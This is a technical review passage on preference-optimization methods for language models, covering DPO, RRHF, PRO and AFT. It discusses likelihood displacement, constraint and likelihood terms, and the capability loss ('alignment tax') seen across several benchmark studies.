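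In *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization*, Im, Danieli and colleagues (2026) found another reason why answers can get better while the probabilities of chosen answers fall. They ran DPO on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and compared each token's log-probability before and after training. Most tokens' log-probabilities changed by less than 2.5, but the token that fell most in each answer typically fell by about 10. A fall of 10 in one token makes the whole answer about 22,000 times less probable, even if the model predicts every other token as well as before. These outliers accounted for a large part of the measured displacement.

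A mathematics problem has only a few correct answers, so almost any probability that leaves a correct answer goes to a wrong one. Razin and colleagues attributed the drops in scores that earlier papers had reported on mathematics and reasoning benchmarks after DPO to catastrophic displacement of this kind. This is an interpretation, since those papers measured accuracy and did not trace where the probability went. If it is right, removing the constraint term should lower performance more on mathematics than on open-ended conversation, which benchmarks can test. The refusal experiment shows that displacement can still be harmful when many answers are acceptable, because there are many ways to decline a harmful request and the probability still went to answers that complied.

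## What happens when the constraint is removed and put back?

The most direct test of a constraint term is to train the same model twice on the same data, once with the term and once without it. In 2023, Wang and colleagues ran an early test of this kind on grade-school mathematics, using three ranking losses on LLaMA-7B, a small open model from Meta. Without a constraint, the model trained with two of the losses solved only about a third as many problems as it did with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) alone, but all three losses beat SFT when a constraint was added.

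### Training a model to rank its own solutions

The idea of using a ranking loss for mathematics came from a weakness of SFT. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned four LLaMA models on GSM8K and had each one write three correct and three incorrect solutions to every training question. They checked how often a correct solution had a higher per-token log-probability than an incorrect one. This ranking accuracy was only 68% to 73%, where guessing would give 50%. On ECQA, a commonsense question set, it was about 62%. Models with higher ranking accuracy also solved more test problems, with a correlation of 0.93 on GSM8K. This suggested that training a model to rank solutions might also make it better at writing them, though four models are too few to prove much, and a stronger model would probably be better at both.

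To test this, the researchers built a dataset called GSM8K-RANK. They picked 1,000 problems at random from GSM8K's training set and generated eight solutions to each. They had ChatGPT grade every solution from 1 to 10, telling it to compare the solution with the reference answer and take off a point for each wrong step. They repeated the grading three times and ranked the solutions by their average grade. They checked 20 examples by hand and found that ChatGPT's grades agreed well with human judgment.

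After SFT on a thousand problems, LLaMA-7B solved 20.82% of the test problems, compared with 36.48% after SFT on all of GSM8K's training problems.

### The detached and the boundary constraint

Wang and colleagues call their method alignment fine-tuning (AFT). Its ranking loss covers every pair in which solution $i$ ranks above solution $j$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rank}}=\log\Big[1+\sum_{i\succ j}\exp(\bar s_j-\bar s_i)\Big]$$

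Here $\bar s$ is again the per-token log-probability. With only two solutions, this is the pairwise logistic loss applied to per-token averages. The gradient for each pair pushes the better solution's score up and the worse one's down, with equal weight. Wang and colleagues suspected that the downward push caused the damage, because the lower-ranked solutions were mostly reasonable text too.

The detached constraint removes the downward push:

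$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{detached}}=\log\Big[1+\sum_{i\succ j}\exp\big(\mathrm{D}(\bar s_j)-\bar s_i\big)\Big]$$

The operator $\mathrm{D}$ leaves the score's value unchanged but treats it as a constant when computing the gradient. Suppose the better solution has a score of −0.40 and the worse one −0.50. Without the constraint, the loss pushes the first score up and the second down, each with a weight of 0.475. With the constraint, the loss still pushes the first score up with the same weight but doesn't directly push the second. The second score can still change because the same parameters produce both scores.

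The remaining objective is a weighted form of SFT that gives the most weight to pairs the model currently ranks in the wrong order. In a ranking of eight solutions without ties, seven rank above at least one other, so training raises the scores of all seven, including any that are wrong.

The boundary constraint keeps the downward push but adds a second term that opposes it:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{boundary}}=\log\Big\{1+\sum_{i\succ j}\big[\exp(\bar s_j-\bar s_i)+\exp(T_{ij}-\bar s_j)\big]\Big\},\qquad T_{ij}=2(m_j-\kappa)-\bar s_i$$

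In this formula, $m_j$ is the lowest score among the solutions that rank above $j$, and $\kappa$ is a slack the developer chooses. The gradient treats $T_{ij}$ as a constant. The first exponential pushes $\bar s_j$ down and the second pushes it up. They are equal when $\bar s_j=m_j-\kappa$, so the net push changes direction at that threshold.

In this example, a chosen solution has a score of −0.40 and a slack of 0.15. The threshold is −0.55, and $T$ is −0.70. The table gives the size of each push before division by their shared denominator.

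| Rejected solution's score | Push down | Push up | Net effect on the rejected solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.50 | 0.905 | 0.819 | 0.086 down |
| −0.55 | 0.861 | 0.861 | none |
| −0.70 | 0.741 | 1.000 | 0.259 up |

The constraint therefore matters even above the threshold. At −0.50, it cancels more than 90% of the downward push.

The best slack depends on the model and the data. Using a validation set, Wang and colleagues chose 0.05 for LLaMA-7B on GSM8K-RANK and 0.15 for the other three models. When they varied the slack from −0.8 to 0.8, accuracy first rose and then fell. If the slack is too small, the model can't separate good solutions from bad ones, and if it is too large, the constraint has little effect.

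### Better at ranking, worse at solving

The next table shows results for LLaMA-7B, averaged over three runs. RRHF and PRO are the two ranking methods described earlier, and the constraint added to them here is the detached one. Every run, including the failed ones, also had an SFT loss on the reference solutions.

| Training | Test problems solved | Ranking accuracy | Perplexity of correct solutions |
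|---|---|---|---|
| SFT alone | 20.82% | 68.72% | 1.60 |
| RRHF, no added constraint | 7.51% | 87.44% | 1.80 |
| RRHF, detached constraint | 25.53% | 79.89% | 1.35 |
| PRO, no added constraint | 18.73% | 86.58% | 2.34 |
| PRO, detached constraint | 25.82% | 80.34% | 1.45 |
| AFT, no constraint | 7.03% | 88.89% | 7.81 |
| AFT, boundary constraint | 26.08% | 81.36% | 1.37 |

Of the 919 test problems, the model solved about 191 after SFT alone, 69 with unconstrained RRHF and 235 with constrained RRHF.

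As intended, the unconstrained losses raised ranking accuracy from 69% to between 87% and 89%. But the model with the highest ranking accuracy solved the fewest problems, the reverse of the correlation that had motivated the method. This is possible because a model can rank two finished solutions correctly and still assign a higher probability to nonsense than to either.

Perplexity is the exponential of the negative per-token log-probability, so a value of 1.60 on the correct solutions means that the model gave each token a probability of about 63% on average. With unconstrained AFT, that probability fell to about 13%. The model had not trained on these newly sampled solutions, so the damage had spread beyond the training examples.

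Perplexity doesn't predict the loss of accuracy very well. Unconstrained PRO raised perplexity to 2.34 and unconstrained RRHF raised it to 1.80, but the PRO model solved more than twice as many problems as the RRHF model. Perplexity is averaged over a solution's tokens, so it can obscure a few that matter a great deal, and it doesn't show which other tokens gained probability.

One math problem shows the damage. It asks how much Kate can make from three boxes of 64 crayons if she melts eight crayons into each muffin-shaped crayon and sells these for $1.50 each. The answer is $36. The SFT model added 8 to 192 instead of dividing, and answered $300. The model with the boundary constraint answered correctly. Without the constraint, the model wrote a few confused steps and then kept repeating the same fragments of division. Ren and Sutherland proposed that squeezing causes this kind of repetition,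 so their account is plausible here, although Wang and colleagues did not measure where the probability went.

### Most of the gain comes from more correct solutions

The constrained models did better than SFT, but ranking may not account for much of the gain. Wang and colleagues also tested rejection sampling fine-tuning (RFT), which adds the best of the model's sampled solutions to the SFT data and uses no ranking loss. LLaMA-7B reached 25.09% with RFT, compared with 25.53% to 26.08% with the constrained ranking losses. The standard deviations over three runs were as large as one point, so these differences are too small to rely on. Across the four LLaMA models, AFT with the boundary constraint scored an average of 0.88 points higher than RFT.

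They also compared the methods on three larger datasets, with about 5,000 to 7,600 training questions each, using only correct and incorrect as labels. AFT's average score ranged from 0.16 points below RFT's to 0.61 points above it, depending on the model and the constraint.

The experiment is therefore much stronger evidence that the downward push did damage than that ranking helps. With AFT's ranking loss, the detached constraint, which removes the push completely, gave 25.68%, and the boundary constraint, which keeps some of it, gave 26.08%. The difference is within the noise.

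### Partial constraints

Wang and colleagues also tried several weaker constraints, including a version of AFT that detached only the lowest-ranked solutions. They reasoned that this might be enough, because each better solution has to stay above the worse ones, and the worst would no longer be pushed down. Accuracy was 12.57%, which is better than 7.03% without any constraint but still far below SFT. A likely reason is that detaching a solution stops only the direct push on it, and its score can still fall when training pushes down similar text in the solutions ranked just above it.

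Another option is to give the ranking loss less weight. In their original paper, Yuan and colleagues found that RRHF did worse with ranking weights of 10 and 100, and settled on 1. Wang and colleagues tried lower weights on GSM8K-RANK:

| Weight of RRHF's ranking loss | 0 (SFT alone) | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test problems solved | 20.82% | 18.75% | 18.01% | 15.05% | 11.79% | 9.83% | 7.51% |

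Accuracy fell at every step, and even at a weight of 0.1 the ranking loss made the model worse than SFT alone. Part of the reason could be that RRHF sums a hinge loss over every pair of solutions, so eight solutions contribute 28 terms against a single SFT loss. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the unconstrained version of AFT's ranking loss did just as badly, even though its logarithm keeps the combined weight of all pairs below one.

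RRHF's hinge loss didn't protect the model either. It stops pushing a pair's scores apart once they are in the right order, but both scores can fall before then.

PRO's dynamic temperature worked better. It makes the push depend on the gap between the two answers' rewards. When the two answers currently score the same, the push's weight is half the reward gap, so it is 0.25 for a gap of 0.5 and 2 for a gap of 4. Without the temperature, the weight would be 0.5 in both cases.

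When Wang and colleagues removed the temperature from PRO, accuracy fell from 18.73% to 7.18%, about the same as RRHF's. When they removed it from the version with the detached constraint, accuracy barely changed, from 25.84% to 25.43%. The temperature therefore seems to have helped mainly by keeping solutions nearly as good as the better one from being pushed down, which was unnecessary once the detached constraint stopped pushing any solutions down.

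Song and colleagues, who developed PRO, had found something similar in dialogue. They measured text quality with BLEU, which counts word sequences that an answer shares with a reference answer. The table shows their results after removing the likelihood term, the temperature, or both.

| Training data | Full PRO | No likelihood term | No temperature | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two human-ranked answers | 21.54 | 9.85 | 21.41 | 5.14 |
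| Third answer from Alpaca, a small model | 22.11 | 18.29 | 21.34 | 2.05 |
| Third answer from ChatGPT | 23.07 | 21.84 | 22.98 | 6.25 |

On the two datasets with a third answer, either part could largely make up for the loss of the other, but removing both made the text much worse. With only two answers, removing the likelihood term alone more than halved BLEU. BLEU is a crude measure, because a good answer can use different words from the reference. But scores from a separate reward model also fell sharply when both parts were missing, for example from 58.72 to 32.33 with the Alpaca answers.

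In these dialogue runs, the temperature hardly mattered as long as the likelihood term was included. On GSM8K-RANK, the temperature mattered a great deal even with an SFT loss. Several differences between the experiments could explain this. Wang and colleagues ranked eight solutions instead of two or three answers, trained at four times the learning rate, and scored the model on exact answers to math problems.

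### Why the SFT loss did not protect the model

The failures on GSM8K-RANK are surprising because every run included a likelihood term, the SFT loss, at full weight, and this term is supposed to prevent them. It may have failed because it was applied to the wrong text. The SFT loss applied to human-written reference solutions, while the ranking loss lowered the likelihood of solutions written in the model's own style. The model has to write in that style at test time, and the SFT loss supports it only indirectly.

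Yuan and colleagues had already seen a model break down despite a likelihood term, though for a different reason. RRHF normally uses answers collected before training. In one experiment, they instead sampled answers from Alpaca as it trained, updating the sampling model every 32 steps. The average reward rose from about −1.0 to 0.34, but the answers became friendly and empty, with one long string of thanks and offers of further help. Their perplexity under a separate GPT-2 model rose from about 15 to 64. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 reduced the perplexity to 20 and the average reward to −0.86, which was still higher than at the start.

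The likelihood term may have made things worse here, because it raised the probability of whichever answer had the highest reward, and the reward model had come to give high scores to empty answers. A likelihood term can protect a model only if the answers it trains the model to produce are good.

### How far the 2023 results apply

All four models that Wang and colleagues tested date from 2023, have 7 or 13 billion parameters, and are weak at mathematics by later standards. Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a much smaller model from 2025, solves about 68% of GSM8K problems before further training. A weak model may be easier to damage because its correct solutions have a smaller lead over its wrong ones.

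The comparison with and without constraints also uses only LLaMA-7B and a single dataset of 1,000 problems. For the other three models, Wang and colleagues report that unconstrained RRHF and PRO always did worse than SFT, but they did not repeat the test with the constraint put back. It is also unclear how much general ability the unconstrained models lost. AFT with a constraint scored slightly higher than SFT on MMLU, but Wang and colleagues did not run that test on any unconstrained model.

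The learning rate could also have contributed. It was $2\times10^{-5}$, as in the original RRHF experiments, but Song and colleagues had used $5\times10^{-6}$ for PRO. PRO might have done less damage at its original rate.

The biggest gap in Wang and colleagues' experiment is that it leaves out DPO, the most widely used of these methods. They argue from DPO's gradient that it has the same weakness and that its small $\beta$ is not an adequate remedy. But they never ran it, because they could find no official code for the version that handles rankings.

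### RRHF on a newer model

Hiss, Dekoninck and Vechev (2026), in *Learning from Saturated Data*, repeated part of the RRHF test on Qwen3-1.7B-Base. The task was to add and subtract six to ten numbers of six to ten digits each. The model sampled eight solutions to each training problem and then judged them in pairs. For the evaluation, the model attempted each of 200 test problems eight times. Pass@1 is the share of all attempts that were correct, and pass@8 is the share of problems solved at least once.

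Their version of RRHF gives less weight to pairs of similar quality. Like the original, it adds a likelihood term on the best solution. They trained on problems the model had solved in at most a quarter of its attempts, and tried ranking weights of 0, 0.01, 0.1, 0.5 and 1. Pass@1 was highest at 0.01, where it was 1.1 points above the result with no ranking loss. Pass@8 was highest at 0.1, with a gain of 1.5 points. The ranking loss hurt performance at weights of 0.5 and 1. The pass@8 gain is only three problems, so even the best weights may not have helped.

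This agrees with the 2023 result that a weight of 1 is too high. But a small weight was harmless here and possibly useful, while on GSM8K-RANK even 0.1 lowered accuracy. One relevant difference is that Hiss and colleagues applied the likelihood term to the model's own best solution, not to one a person had written.

They then removed parts of the loss one at a time, with a ranking weight of 0.1 in the full version:

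| Training | Pass@1 | Pass@8 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, no further training | 10.63% | 51.50% |
| Full loss | 39.75% | 77.50% |
| No likelihood term | 6.69% | 28.00% |
| No hinge | 36.56% | 74.00% |
| All pairs weighted equally | 39.62% | 77.00% |

Without the hinge, the loss keeps pushing pairs apart after they are in the right order. This lowered performance by about three points. Removing the likelihood term lowered it by 33 points and left the model worse than before training.

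The second comparison is hard to interpret because the likelihood term limits the damage from ranking and also teaches the model to write good solutions, so removing it takes away both effects. Most of the 33-point difference probably comes from losing the teaching effect, since training with the likelihood term and no ranking loss did almost as well as the full method. The evidence that the term also limits damage is that, without it, performance fell below the base model's, from 10.63% to 6.69% in pass@1 and from 51.50% to 28.00% in pass@8. The detached constraint gives a cleaner test of this protective effect because it removes the push on rejected answers and leaves the SFT loss unchanged.

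Hiss and colleagues tested the side effects of ranking more directly with a control experiment on GSM8K. They took problems that the model always solved and ranked its correct solutions at random, so the order contained no useful information. SFT gave a pass@1 of 68.10%, while RRHF with the random ranking gave 64.57%, even with a ranking weight of 0.1 and the likelihood term in place. Pass@8 did not fall, so the model could still solve the problems, but less reliably. DPO with random labels scored 67.74%, almost the same as the base model's 67.83%.

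DPO was less safe when Hiss and colleagues used it on easier addition problems, with the model's own judgments as labels. With $\beta$ at the common value of 0.1, pass@1 fell to 5.06%, less than half the base model's score. With $\beta$ at 5, it was 13.56%, still below SFT's 14.62%. The judgments were unreliable, so these results may reflect noisy labels more than DPO in general.

### Removing the likelihood term from other methods

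Other recent papers combine a likelihood term with methods closer to DPO, mostly for models that act as agents, and some have measured what happens without that term. In *Agentic-DPO*, Chen and Yuille (2026) train a model to use tools by comparing an expert's action at each step with a different action the model might have taken. They first run SFT on the expert's actions, then combine DPO with an SFT loss at a weight of 0.5. They call the SFT loss an anchor because it keeps the expert's action from losing probability when DPO lowers the probability of the alternative.

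Removing this SFT loss would take away a source of training signal as well as an anchor, as it did for RRHF. In a simplified setting, Chen and Yuille prove that the SFT and DPO losses push the model in the same direction at the start of training, with weights of 0.5 and $\beta/2$ respectively. They use a $\beta$ of only 0.008, so DPO's weight is 0.004 and the SFT loss supplies more than 99% of the initial push.

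*PGPO* (2025), which trains agents to plan in a form of pseudocode, found that removing the SFT loss hurt more than removing any other component it tested. But *Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards* (2026), which studies models that handle images, reports that the effect of the SFT loss depends on the task. The loss made training more stable but could also make the model overfit on simple examples.

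The most informative of these experiments comes from robotics. *FlowPRO* (2026) trains robots with a loss based on the proximalised method of Guo and colleagues (unrelated to the PRO of Song and colleagues), which adds a regulariser to keep log-ratios from drifting apart without limit. The full loss also includes an SFT term, so the two constraints can be removed separately. Without the SFT term, the success rate fell from 94% to 88% in familiar starting positions and from 91% to 81% in unfamiliar ones. The regulariser alone prevented a collapse but did little to pull the robot towards the better action.

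Removing only the regulariser left DPO with an SFT loss, a common combination for language models. The SFT term kept the chosen action's log-ratio high, but the rejected action's fell without limit because nothing constrained it. Plain DPO, with neither constraint, showed the most extreme failure. Robot actions are continuous movements instead of tokens, so the success rates don't carry over to language models. But the SFT term has the same limitation in language models, because it also applies only to chosen answers.

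## How much capability do preference-trained models lose?

OpenAI reported an alignment tax, a loss of capability caused by alignment training, in its InstructGPT models in 2022. Researchers have kept finding one since, but its size varies widely. The same training can lower one model's mathematics score by almost nine points and leave another's nearly unchanged. Some reported losses also come from how researchers score the answers.

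### DPO on two models from 2024

Kim, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models*, measured how much capability Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct lost after DPO without a likelihood term. They trained the models separately on the helpfulness part (43,835 pairs) and the harmlessness part (42,537 pairs) of HH-RLHF. Anthropic published this dataset in 2022, and it contains conversations in which people picked the better of two replies from an AI assistant.

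After training on the helpfulness data, Llama's score fell from 84.91% to 76.27% on GSM8K, from 80.55% to 70.68% on IFEval, and from 68.78% to 66.22% on MMLU. The table gives the changes in percentage points for both models. ARC-Challenge is a multiple-choice test of school science.

| Model and data | MMLU | ARC-Challenge | IFEval | HumanEval | GSM8K | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, helpfulness | −2.56 | −2.05 | −9.87 | −3.66 | −8.64 | −5.35 |
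| Llama, harmlessness | −3.12 | −3.76 | −6.43 | −5.48 | −8.34 | −5.42 |
| Qwen, helpfulness | −0.47 | 0.00 | −5.99 | −4.88 | −0.23 | −2.31 |
| Qwen, harmlessness | −0.49 | −0.77 | −2.84 | 0.00 | −3.34 | −1.49 |

Llama lost much more capability than Qwen, although both were trained on the same data with the same loss function. Both models kept most of their knowledge but got worse at following instructions. Small differences in the table may be due to chance, because Kim and colleagues give no error ranges and some of the benchmarks are short. Qwen's drop of 4.88 points on HumanEval, for example, is eight tasks out of 164. Llama's drops on GSM8K are too large to explain by chance.

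Kim and colleagues also trained more aggressively than usual, making three passes through the data at a learning rate of $5\times10^{-6}$. In their comparison of methods, Meng and colleagues made one pass, at rates between $3\times10^{-7}$ and $10^{-6}$. A developer who used fewer passes or a lower learning rate might lose less capability.

Llama's preference accuracy did improve, from 61.64% to 65.40%. This is the share of held-out pairs in which the model gives the chosen answer a higher total log-probability than the rejected one. Kim and colleagues use it as their measure of alignment, but the runs on GSM8K-RANK showed that a model can get better at ranking answers while getting worse at writing them.

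### Training on a twentieth of the data

Kim and colleagues then repeated the training on subsets with only 5% of the pairs. These are their results for Llama on the helpfulness data:

| Training pairs | GSM8K | IFEval | HumanEval | Average loss | Gain in preference accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 76.27% | 70.68% | 62.80% | 5.35 | 3.76 |
| Random 5% | 83.17% | 80.20% | 59.15% | 2.09 | 3.16 |
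| 5% chosen by Selective DPO | 79.30% | 68.10% | 59.76% | 5.18 | 5.64 |
| 5% chosen by BALIGN | 85.60% | 78.48% | 64.63% | 0.86 | 4.61 |

Training on a random subset raised preference accuracy by 3.16 points, compared with 3.76 for the full set, and the average capability loss was 2.09 points instead of 5.35. About 70% of the remaining loss came from HumanEval, where the model completed 12 fewer tasks than before training. It lost only 1.74 points on GSM8K and 0.35 on IFEval.

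One reason is that a smaller dataset means less training. With batches of 128 pairs, three passes through the full data take about 1,030 updates, and three passes through 5% of it take about 50. But the number of updates can't be the only cause, because Selective DPO, an earlier method, reduced capability almost as much as the full dataset did while also using only 5% of the data. It keeps the pairs on which separately trained DPO models have the lowest loss, which are the easiest to rank. Training on these pairs raised preference accuracy more than training on the full dataset did, so they were effective training data.

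BALIGN, the method that Kim and colleagues propose, gives each pair a risk score and keeps the pairs with the lowest scores. The score adds up three features, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1:

$$s=\tilde s_{\text{margin}}+\tilde s_{\text{length}}+\lambda\,\tilde s_{\text{similarity}}$$

The margin is the log-probability per token of the chosen answer minus that of the rejected one, measured before training. A large positive margin means the model already agrees with the label and has little to learn from the pair, while a large negative margin means training has to overturn something the model has learned firmly. Kim and colleagues found positive margins more harmful, so for Llama they calculate a pair's risk by multiplying a positive margin by 0.75 or the absolute value of a negative one by 0.25. If the chosen answer has a log-probability of −0.8 per token and the rejected one −1.2, the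 risk before rescaling is 0.30. It would be 0.10 if the labels were swapped.

The length feature is there because DPO sums log-ratios over whole answers. Suppose training has raised the log-ratio by 0.05 per token in both answers, and the chosen answer has 300 tokens and the rejected one 100. The total log-ratios are then 15 and 5, and the gap of 10 lowers the loss even though the model has not learned to prefer the content of either answer. This risk grows with the difference in length.

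Kim and colleagues compute the similarity feature by comparing the words in the prompt and chosen answer with those in a sample of general benchmark data, giving more weight to rare words. They argue that training on similar text changes the same parameters and so interferes with what the model has already learned.

To test the three features, they divided the preference data into five equal groups by each one and trained a separate Llama model on every group. The table gives the average loss in capability, in points:

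| Feature | Lowest risk | Second | Third | Fourth | Highest risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin before training | 0.08 | 0.37 | 0.52 | 0.84 | 3.48 |
| Length difference | 0.38 | 0.82 | 1.77 | 1.35 | 2.19 |
| Similarity to benchmark data | 0.95 | 1.43 | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.85 |

Most of the capability loss from the margin feature came from the riskiest fifth of the pairs. Similarity did not predict capability loss, which counts against the argument about interference. However, the model learned less when similarity was higher. Preference accuracy rose by 3.80 points in the least similar group and by 1.67 points in the most similar one.

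On the helpfulness data, the average loss was much smaller with BALIGN than with a random subset, at 0.86 points against 2.09. On the harmlessness data, Llama lost 0.93 points with BALIGN and 1.08 with a random subset, so nearly all of the improvement over the full dataset came from training on fewer pairs. BALIGN still raised preference accuracy more there, by 10.82 points against 7.00. Kim and colleagues tuned BALIGN on held-out questions from the same benchmarks they used for the final test, so it may be less effective at protecting abilities that those benchmarks don't measure.

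Pairs that are easy to rank may be useful for chat. In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) sorted UltraFeedback pairs by the difference between the two answers' quality ratings and ran DPO on 5,000 pairs from each of three levels. Llama-3-8B gave the best chat replies after training on the pairs with the largest differences. A gap in quality ratings differs from a gap in log-probabilities, and they measured chat performance, not mathematics. Still, their result and that of Selective DPO suggest that the pairs with the clearest preference signal aren't necessarily the safest.

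### Nine methods and four starting models

In 2024, Meng and colleagues ran the widest early comparison, testing nine preference methods on six benchmarks. They started from four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They trained the two "Base" models themselves, using SFT on an open chat dataset. The two "Instruct" models were released chat models, which also generated the answers for their own preference pairs. The prompts for all four models came from UltraFeedback.

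Scores on MMLU, which tests knowledge, hardly changed. The largest fall across the 36 combinations of method and starting model was 2.7 points. Scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model avoids repeating common misconceptions, rose in 33 of the 36. GSM8K scores were much less stable. They fell in 29 combinations and rose in seven, ranging from a loss of 24.8 points to a gain of 14.0.

The table shows GSM8K scores in percent. R-DPO is DPO with an extra term to stop the model from exploiting answer length.

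| Method | Likelihood term | Mistral-Base | Mistral-Instruct | Llama-3-Base | Llama-3-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | | 28.13 | 40.49 | 46.32 | 68.69 |
| RRHF | Yes | 4.78 | 37.76 | 44.28 | 66.11 |
| SLiC-HF | Yes | 33.74 | 39.65 | 48.82 | 66.57 |
| CPO | Yes | 33.06 | 38.74 | 46.93 | 67.40 |
| ORPO | Yes | 42.15 | 36.85 | 50.04 | 64.59 |
| DPO | No | 21.76 | 40.33 | 38.67 | 49.81 |
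| IPO | No | 27.14 | 39.42 | 22.67 | 58.23 |
| KTO | No | 38.51 | 38.82 | 38.97 | 57.01 |
| R-DPO | No | 18.12 | 37.00 | 39.27 | 43.90 |
| SimPO | No | 22.21 | 35.25 | 31.54 | 50.72 |

An average over benchmarks can hide a large loss on one of them. DPO lowered Llama-3-Instruct's average over six benchmarks by only one point, from 66.89 to 65.86, even though its GSM8K score fell by almost 19 points. Gains on other benchmarks, including seven points on TruthfulQA, made up for most of that drop.

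On both Llama models, every method with a likelihood term did better on GSM8K than every method without one. Llama-3-Instruct scored 68.69% before preference training. It scored between 64.6% and 67.4% after training with a likelihood term, and between 43.9% and 58.2% after training without one. Meng and colleagues suggest that ORPO's SFT loss is the main reason it preserved GSM8K performance.

The Mistral models don't show this pattern. On Mistral-Instruct, the two groups both average about 38%. On Mistral-Base, RRHF fell from 28.13% to 4.78% despite its likelihood term, and KTO rose to 38.51% without one.

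The table doesn't isolate the effect of the likelihood term, because the methods also differ in their ranking losses and in their learning rates, which Meng and colleagues chose separately for each method.

ORPO's Mistral-Base model may have had a different starting point from the other methods' models. Meng and colleagues state that they started ORPO from the same SFT models as the other methods, but ORPO doesn't need a separate SFT phase. On MMLU, no other method gained more than 0.8 points over the SFT model, while ORPO gained 3.1, which is more knowledge than preference training usually adds. If the starting point was different, ORPO's 14-point gain on GSM8K is weak evidence about the effect of preference training.

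The methods that preserved mathematics improved chat the least, which suggests another explanation for the pattern on the Llama models. Meng and colleagues measured chat performance with AlpacaEval 2, which uses GPT-4 Turbo to compare a model's replies to 805 prompts with those of a baseline model. The length-controlled win rate corrects for the judge's bias toward long replies. Llama-3-Instruct started at 26.0% and reached between 26.9% and 31.3% with the four methods that have a likelihood term, and between 33.1% and 44.7% with the other five.

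Across the nine methods, the correlation between this win rate and the GSM8K score is −0.91. Llama-3-Base shows the same split, where the four methods with a likelihood term rank last for chat. The likelihood term may have preserved the models' math ability, or these methods may have changed the models less. The table is consistent with both explanations. A fair comparison would first match the methods on chat performance and then compare how much capability the models lose.

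### Runs that lost nothing

Preference training without a likelihood term doesn't always lower mathematics scores. KTO raised Mistral-Base's score by ten points, and DPO lowered Mistral-Instruct's by only 0.16 points. In experiments by Kim and colleagues, plain DPO on the full helpfulness data left Qwen2.5's GSM8K score almost unchanged. Training on 5% of the pairs, chosen by two other selection methods, DSIR and NICE, raised it from 84.08% to 86.50% and 87.49% respectively. But both methods lowered Llama's GSM8K score, NICE by five points, so neither reliably avoids a loss.

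A weak starting score may explain some of the gains. If SFT on chat data has made a model answer too briefly, preference training can make it write out its working again, which raises its score without adding mathematical ability. Meng and colleagues did not test this explanation for KTO. Preference training can also cause an apparent loss if it teaches the model a habit that lowers its score without reducing its ability.

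Evaluation also varies between research groups, even for identical models. Pang and colleagues retested the models that Meng and colleagues had released. On AlpacaEval 2, the SLiC-HF version of Llama-3-Base had a length-controlled win rate of 5.2%, compared with 12.3% in the original paper. On Arena-Hard, another chat benchmark with a language model as judge, the same model's win rate was 14.4% instead of 6.0%. The weights were the same, so the differences must come from the evaluation, for example from the judge or from how the model sampled its replies. Scores on math problems with exact answers depend less on the judge, but it is still risky to compare a score before training from one paper with a score after training from another.

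### Lost ability or a changed format?

Differences in scoring may partly explain why knowledge scores stay flat while mathematics scores fall. Kim and colleagues scored MMLU and the other multiple-choice benchmarks by comparing the probabilities that the model gives to the options. The model doesn't write an answer, so it can't lose points for an unexpected format. On GSM8K, a program has to find the final number in the model's text, so a model that has learned to end with a friendly remark containing another number could lose the point for a correct solution.

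Meng and colleagues name mismatched chat templates as one possible cause of the drops in GSM8K scores. A chat template is the set of markers that separate a user's message from the model's reply. If the benchmark prompt lacks the markers used in training, its format is unfamiliar to the model. But Llama-3-Instruct scored 68.69% on GSM8K before preference training, so a mismatch can explain the drop only if preference training made the model depend more on its template. Running the benchmark with and without the template, before and after preference training, would show whether it did.

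A fall in the probability of a particular correct answer doesn't necessarily mean that the model has lost capability. *MaPPO* (Lan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the model must work out how long a printer that prints 17 pages a minute will take to print 200. Both answers in the pair correctly reach 12 minutes, with slightly different wording and reward scores of 0.95 and 0.91. DPO lowered the log-probability of the chosen answer from −14.3 to −121.5 and that of the rejected one from −43.4 to −443.2, but the model might still reach 12 minutes with different wording.

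### Three narrow tasks with careful scoring

*The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (Yuan, 2026) separated content errors from format changes. Ye Yuan, an independent researcher who was not involved in RRHF, trained the small open model Qwen3.5-4B with a version of DPO that averages log-ratios per token, plus a likelihood term with a weight of 0.5. The training changed only added parameters, equal to 0.034% of the model.

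The 549 training pairs were about reports that companies file with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. In 378 of them, the chosen answer was a detailed analysis of about 200 words, and the rejected answer was a shorter version of it without the numbers, dates and section references. In the other 171, both answers were instructions to call a software tool, and the rejected one named the wrong tool.

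Yuan then tested the model on three tasks with 160 questions each. In the extraction task, the model had to give the company's stock symbol, the section and the date of a filing. In the tool task, it had to write a correct tool call. In the routing task, it had to sort a question into one of five categories by writing a fixed label such as COMPANY_DEEP_DIVE.

Many studies conclude that a model has kept an ability because they find no significant difference, but a small or noisy study will often miss a real loss. Yuan therefore used an equivalence test, which requires evidence that any change is small. An ability counted as preserved only if the 90% confidence interval for the change lay entirely within five points of zero, both when calculated from the variation between training runs and when calculated from the variation between questions. At least seven of the eight runs also had to stay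 within five points individually.

| Task | Before | After, mean of 8 runs | Change in points | 90% interval over questions | Preserved? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction | 97.50% | 96.95% | −0.55 | −1.80 to +0.86 | Yes |
| Tool calls | 98.75% | 95.23% | −3.52 | −5.31 to −1.95 | Not shown |
| Routing | 93.75% | 63.59% | −30.16 | −34.92 to −25.47 | No |

The losses on the tool task were mostly real mistakes rather than formatting errors. Over the eight runs, the model got 45 answers wrong that it had got right before training. It gave the wrong stock symbol in 35 of them, called the wrong tool in seven, and broke the format in only three.

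Routing errors were more mixed. At the end of training, 10.6% of answers did not begin with a valid label, often because the model had invented one in the right style, such as TOTAL_REVENUES_2023_Q2. Another 25.8% began with a valid label for the wrong category. Before training, the two kinds of error together affected only 6.25% of answers, so at least 19 of the 30 lost points come from choosing the wrong category, which better formatting would not have fixed.

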